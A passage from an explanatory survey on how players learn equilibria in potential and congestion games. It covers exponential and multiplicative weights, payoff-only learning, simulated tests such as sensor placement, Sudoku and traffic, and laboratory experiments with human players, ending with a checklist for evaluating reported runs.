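where η is the step size. The formula resembles log-linear learning, but it uses accumulated payoffs instead of the payoffs against the others' current actions.

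*Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games* (Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos, 2009) proves that multiplicative updates lead to pure equilibria in almost all congestion games with finitely many players. Vanishing regret alone does not guarantee this.

The step size η matters when players update simultaneously. Suppose two drivers choose between two identical roads, where a trip costs 1 alone and 2 if they share a road. They start with identical probabilities that slightly favour one road. With η = 10, each driver eventually chooses the same favoured road with probability 99.3%, and the favoured road switches every round, so they share a road in nearly 99% of rounds. If their starting probabilities differ, they can end up on separate roads.

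Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, show that exponential updates with a constant step size can produce cycles and even chaos. They also prove that a nearly identical rule, in which players multiply each action's probability by 1 − η × cost and then rescale, converges to exact equilibria for any constant η that keeps the multipliers positive.

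For exponential weights and related rules, *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* proves that the potential never falls if η is small enough, even when all players update at once. However, the players can still take extremely long to reach equilibrium. Suppose one action's payoff is 1 higher than another's for 1,000 rounds, and then the payoffs swap. A player using exponential weights needs another 1,000 rounds before the second action becomes more likely, whatever η is. A player using regret matching plus who began with equal probabilities would need one round.

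This delay, on a similar staircase, gives the paper's exponential lower bound, which holds whether or not players take turns and even if η shrinks over time. The paper also shows that if players take turns and change strategy only when they would gain at least δ, any rule with vanishing regret leads to an approximate equilibrium. Its upper bound on the time this takes is exponential in 1/δ².

Fictitious play, the limit of these rules as η grows, can be even slower, taking time *doubly* exponential in n when there are n players with two actions each. The proof uses a path through the action profiles on which only one player can improve at each step, as in the staircase. This path can be exponentially long in n, and the time spent on each step again grows faster than exponentially along it.

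Exponential weights do much better when each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. Vu, Antonakopoulos and Mertikopoulos (2021), in *Fast Routing under Uncertainty*, report that the distance from equilibrium then shrinks like 1/√T over T rounds, even if travel costs fluctuate randomly. If delays never fall as traffic increases, the potential in such games has no inferior peaks where players could get stuck.

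### Learning from payoffs alone

Players who see only the payoffs they receive can estimate what their other actions would have earned. They divide the payoff they receive by the probability of the action they chose, and record zero for the other actions. If a player chooses A with probability 0.8 and earns 40 from it, they record 50 for A in 80% of rounds and zero in the rest, which averages to the correct value of 40. As in modified regret matching, the players have to keep exploring.

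Heliou, Cohen and Mertikopoulos (2017), in *Learning with Bandit Feedback in Potential Games*, study both kinds of information. When players observe noisy counterfactual payoffs, exponential weights converge to a Nash equilibrium with probability one, and quickly once the players are close to it. When players observe only the payoffs they receive, Heliou and colleagues prove that the weights converge to an approximate equilibrium if players explore at a constant rate, and to an exact one if they reduce exploration at a suitable speed. Babichenko's theorem still applies because only the players' action probabilities converge.

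*Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games* (Dong, Wang and Yu, 2024) gives an explicit bound for a different payoff-only rule. Each player keeps a running average of the estimates, shifts a little probability each round to the action that looks best, and reserves some for random exploration. The number of rounds needed grows like 1/δ⁵ and with the number of players to the power 75/8, which is a factor of more than two billion for ten players. The theorem guarantees that an approximate equilibrium occurs in some round but doesn't identify which one.

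Players can speed up the final approach to a strict equilibrium by adding momentum. Near such an equilibrium, ordinary exponential weights reduce the probability of a mistake by a roughly constant factor per round. *Accelerated Regularized Learning in Finite N-Person Games* (Lotidis, Giannou and colleagues, 2024) proposes an accelerated version in which this factor improves from round to round, even with payoff-only information. The guarantee applies only near the equilibrium, so it does not limit the time players might spend on a staircase first.

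No comparable theorem exists yet for regret matching plus with payoff-only information. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana explain that their argument works only if every update raises the player's average payoff, and that noisy estimates can make an update lower it.

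## Tests in simulated systems and with human players

In his 2007 dissertation, Marden tested log-linear learning on sensor placement and Sudoku puzzles, and the regret rule with inertia on a traffic problem. The dissertation includes one run per set-up and no comparisons with other methods. These runs are evidence that the rules can work, but not of how fast or reliably they work in general.

### Simulated sensors, puzzles and drivers

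The 18 sensors have to cover a grid of 100 by 100 squares. Each square has a value, such as the probability that an enemy submarine is there, and the values add up to 1. Six sensors detect everything within a radius of 6 squares, six within 12 and six within 18. Each sensor's payoff is its marginal contribution to the total value covered, which makes the total value the game's potential function. All the sensors start in the same corner and can move only a short distance at a time. Marden therefore used binary log-linear learning, with β = 0.6, and plotted the total value covered over about 500 rounds.

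This run is hard to interpret without a baseline. Sensors placed uniformly at random would cover about 63% of the value on average, if most of it lies away from the edges. Sensors that start in a corner also cover more as they spread out, even if they move at random. β = 0.6 is very low for payoffs between 0 and 1, since a sensor that could gain 0.1 by moving would move with probability 51.5%. Unless the simulation used larger payoffs than the dissertation describes, the sensors moved almost at random.

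In the Sudoku game, each empty cell is a player that picks a digit from 1 to 9 and loses 1 for every clash with the same digit in its row, column or box. The potential is minus the number of clashes, so it reaches its maximum of 0 only when the players have solved the puzzle. Marden raised β by 1 every 5,000 rounds. The players solved the first puzzle, which had 53 empty cells, after about 17,000 rounds, when β had reached 3.4. They also solved a puzzle classified as very hard, in a much longer run whose plot extends to 700,000 rounds.

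Random search would be hopeless here, because there are about 4 × 10⁵⁰ ways to fill 53 cells, but it is also a weak baseline. An ordinary program that fills in one cell at a time and backtracks after a contradiction solves most Sudoku puzzles in a fraction of a second. Sudoku is also unusual because the highest possible potential is known in advance, so an observer can tell when to stop. β eventually rises much faster under this schedule than under the logarithmic schedules that guarantee success, so another run might have got stuck with a few clashes left.

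In the traffic simulation, 100 drivers chose among five parallel roads, and the delay on each road rose linearly with the number of drivers using it. The drivers discounted old regrets with ρ = 0.1. They followed their regrets in 85% of rounds and otherwise repeated their last road. They started on random roads. The number on each road fluctuated at first but stabilised within the 250 rounds shown, with nearly equal delays on all five. Each driver needed to know only the delays on the five roads, whereas a driver using fictitious play would have had to consider about 10⁶⁹ combinations of the other 99 drivers' choices.

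Nearly equal delays suggest an equilibrium, but a direct test would check whether any driver could save time by switching. A useful baseline would have been to let one driver at a time move to the fastest road, which also leads to an equilibrium in any congestion game.

In *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021), simulated players on random networks have four neighbours each. They start from random actions and follow log-linear learning while β rises from 0 to above 10. The article plots the outcomes against separate calculations of what the potential maximisers look like. This comparison can show whether players have reached the maximiser or have merely stopped moving.

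### Whether people avoid costly mistakes

Experiments with people can test the central assumption of log-linear learning, that players make a mistake less often the more it reduces their payoff. *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions* (Mäs and Helbing, 2020) reports on 13 groups of 20 people who played a coordination game for 150 rounds. Each person had four neighbours in a network, and everyone chose red or blue at the same time. A person earned 1 for each neighbour who chose the same colour, plus a bonus for choosing their favourite colour, which was red for half the group and blue for the rest. Participants saw their neighbours' last choices but not their payoffs or the shape of the network.

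In *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games* (Mäs and Nax, 2016), people chose the best reply to their neighbours' last choices in 96% of decisions. Among the other 4%, mistakes that lowered a person's payoff more were rarer, as log-linear learning predicts. Mäs and Helbing estimate β at 1.5. At that value, people make a mistake that lowers their payoff by 1 about 18% of the time, and one that lowers it by 3 only about 1% of the time. Mäs and Nax also found that some people made more mistakes than others, and that mistakes depended on the pattern of recent payoffs in ways that resemble trial-and-error learning.

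This game has an exact potential, equal to the number of linked pairs that match plus the bonuses of everyone who plays their favourite colour, so we can compare the groups' choices with those that log-linear learning favours. Each person had two neighbours with the same favourite colour as their own in the mixed network and none in the opposed network.

| Network and bonus | Potential if all play their favourites | Potential if all play one colour | What the groups did |
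|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, bonus 1 | 40 | 50 | All three agreed on one colour |
| Mixed, bonus 3 | 80 | 70 | All three kept to their favourites |
| Opposed, bonus 1 | 20 | 50 | All three agreed on one colour |
| Opposed, bonus 3 | 60 | 70 | All four agreed on one colour, but one agreement later broke down |

In each case, the groups ended at the profile with the higher potential. In the mixed network with a bonus of 3, they did so even though agreeing on one colour would have raised the average payoff from 5 to 5.5. But 78% of people chose their favourite colour in the first round, so these groups may have stayed where they started. The mixed network with a bonus of 1 gives better evidence, because players who only played best replies would have remained divided.

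In the opposed network, best replies make the two halves of the group swap colours every round when everyone moves at once. Simulated players following the logit rule with β = 1.5 and a bonus of 1 kept swapping for all 150 rounds, but real participants soon stopped. Mäs and Helbing had expected them to stop, because people who see their neighbours alternate have no reason to assume that those neighbours will repeat their last choice. A rule can therefore describe nearly all individual choices correctly and still predict the group's behaviour wrongly.

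Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, found a different pattern of mistakes. Their groups of 20 played a similar game for 200 rounds, but everyone interacted with everyone else. More than 92% of choices were best replies. Mistakes depended on the payoff from the best reply but not on the payoff from the mistaken action, and they became rarer over time. Lim and Neary note that half of the treatments analysed by Mäs and Nax had only six payoff levels, while each of their own had 80. In their game, however, both payoffs depend on how many others choose each action, so the effects of the two payoffs can be separated only by comparing different groups, actions or treatments.

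This disagreement matters for equilibrium selection. In the A/B game, the best reply pays 40 at AA and 50 at BB. If people make fewer mistakes when the best reply pays more, whatever the other action pays, they will leave BB less often than AA. They would then favour BB, whereas log-linear learning predicts AA.

People also make some mistakes on purpose. In exit surveys, some of Lim and Neary's participants said they had deviated to signal that they were unhappy with the current outcome. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) reports that the mistake rate in that experiment was 2.25% when the best reply was a person's preferred action and 20.85% when it was not.

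In some experiments, people follow best replies less closely. Participants in *Coordination on Networks* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2013) did not use a pure best-reply rule. Simulations had suggested that players would reach the higher-paying outcome more often in tightly clustered networks than in random ones, but the participants did not. The simulations matched the experiment only after the researchers programmed in the rule that participants had used.

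### People who see only their own payoffs

*Learning in a black box* (Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with 236 people in 16 sessions, with 80 decisions each. In the black-box treatment, participants received 40 coins per round and could put any number into a "black box", which returned coins according to a formula with a random component. They were in fact playing a contribution game in groups of four that changed every round. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 or 6.4 and divided the result equally, so each contributed coin returned 0.4 or 1.6 coins to its owner. Players therefore earned most by contributing nothing in the first case and everything in the second, whatever the others did.

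The table covers the eight sessions that began with the black box, so these participants had not yet learned the rules of the game.

| Behaviour | After a fall in payoff | After a steady or higher payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the same contribution | 23% | 33% |
| Average size of a change, in coins | 11.4 | 9.2 |
| Standard deviation of changes, in coins | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| Went back to the old contribution after trying a new one | 21% | 8% |
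| Average next change after raising the contribution | −6.5 | −1.6 |
| Average next change after lowering the contribution | +5.5 | +2.5 |

These differences are in the direction that trial-and-error rules assume, since people searched more, and more widely, after a disappointment. Most of the differences also appeared when participants knew the rules and saw the others' contributions. But people experimented far more than the theorems allow. Even when their payoffs had not fallen, they changed their contribution in two thirds of rounds, whereas a content player under Young's rule does so only with the small probability ε.

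With the low return, contributions gradually fell from near-random levels towards zero. With the high return, some people learned to contribute everything and others did not. In either game, changing one's own contribution by 10 coins could raise or lower one's payoff by 6. A 20-coin change in the others' total contribution, however, changed it by 8 with the low return and by 32 with the high return. This made it harder for people to see the effect of their own choice when the return was high, and Nax and colleagues suggest that this variability may have slowed learning. Learning would be harder still in a coordination game, where the best action depends on what the others do.

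### People who see their regrets

In *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium* (2021), Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues tested how people respond to regret. In 24 online sessions, 274 people each played eight games of 50 rounds, with the same partner throughout each game. Some pairs played chicken, in which each player is either tough or soft. Two soft players get 500 each and two tough players get 100 each. If only one is tough, that player gets 600 and the other gets 200. The pure equilibria are the two profiles with exactly one tough player, and both maximise the game's potential.

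The screen showed either the average payoff the other action would have earned in place of the current one, or the average payoff each action had actually earned. In the high-information version, participants also saw their payoff matrix and their partner's actions and payoffs. The table shows how often pairs of players reached each outcome in the last 30 rounds of a game.

| Information | One tough (pure equilibria) | Both soft | Both tough |
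|---|---|---|---|
| Low, counterfactual payoffs | 85% | 7% | 7% |
| Low, actual averages | 49% | 39% | 12% |
| High, counterfactual payoffs | 26% | 58% | 17% |
| High, actual averages | 34% | 44% | 23% |

People with little other information reached a pure equilibrium much more often when they saw counterfactual payoffs. When both players are soft, the counterfactual display shows that being tough would have paid 600. But the average payoff for being tough changes only when the player tries it again, and it may still reflect earlier rounds in which both were tough.

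When players had more information, many pairs cooperated and earned 500 each instead of playing an equilibrium that pays an average of 400. They faced the same partner for 50 rounds, so cooperating was hardly a failure to learn. It shows that a rule designed to reach equilibria of the stage game may describe people badly once they understand the game.

Friedman and colleagues fitted a logit model in which an extra factor scales down the probability of switching. In the low-information chicken games, this factor was 0.48, so people switched about half as often as the logit formula alone implies. The estimated β was 2.90 with counterfactual payoffs and 0.51 with actual averages. With high information and counterfactual payoffs it was −1.42, because cooperating players kept passing up the action with the higher counterfactual payoff.

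In a second game, which had three actions and no pure equilibrium, the factor was between 0.97 and 0.99, so there was almost no inertia. People also responded to negative regrets, which regret matching ignores. With low information and counterfactual payoffs, this response was about 79% as strong as their response to positive regrets.

The experiment is also relevant to the theorem that regret matching leads to correlated equilibria. With low information and counterfactual payoffs, 57% of pairs playing chicken had average payoffs in the range that correlated equilibria allow, compared with 27% expected by chance. In the second game, the figures were 43% and 11%. However, pairs can earn payoffs in this range without playing a correlated equilibrium.

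Laboratory sessions are too short to test most long-run claims. In the A/B game at β = 0.5, a pair that starts at BB has less than a 0.5% chance of reaching AA within 200 rounds. Experiments are better suited to testing assumptions about single decisions, such as how the chance of a mistake depends on how much payoff the player loses by making it.

### A checklist for reported runs

- **What did the players observe?** Success with counterfactual payoffs is not evidence for a payoff-only version of the same rule. Shared clocks and averaged measurements also count as information.
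- **How many starting points and runs were there?** Ten successes in ten independent runs are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to 26%. The starting points should include known poor equilibria.
- **How large was the noise compared with the payoffs?** For log-linear learning, multiply β by a typical loss. A result near zero, as in the sensor run, means nearly random choice. If the researchers tried several settings first, the rounds spent on those trials belong in the reported learning time.
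- **What counted as success?** Steady play, equal delays and low regret can all occur away from the best equilibrium. Check whether any player could gain by switching and, if the claim is about the potential maximiser, compare the final potential with a separately calculated maximum.
- **How would random search have done?** If a share f of all profiles counts as a success, random draws find one after 1/f rounds on average. For the 18 commuters, that is only 14 rounds, although somebody would have to recognise the equilibrium and tell the drivers to stop. One-at-a-time best replies are a harder baseline to beat.
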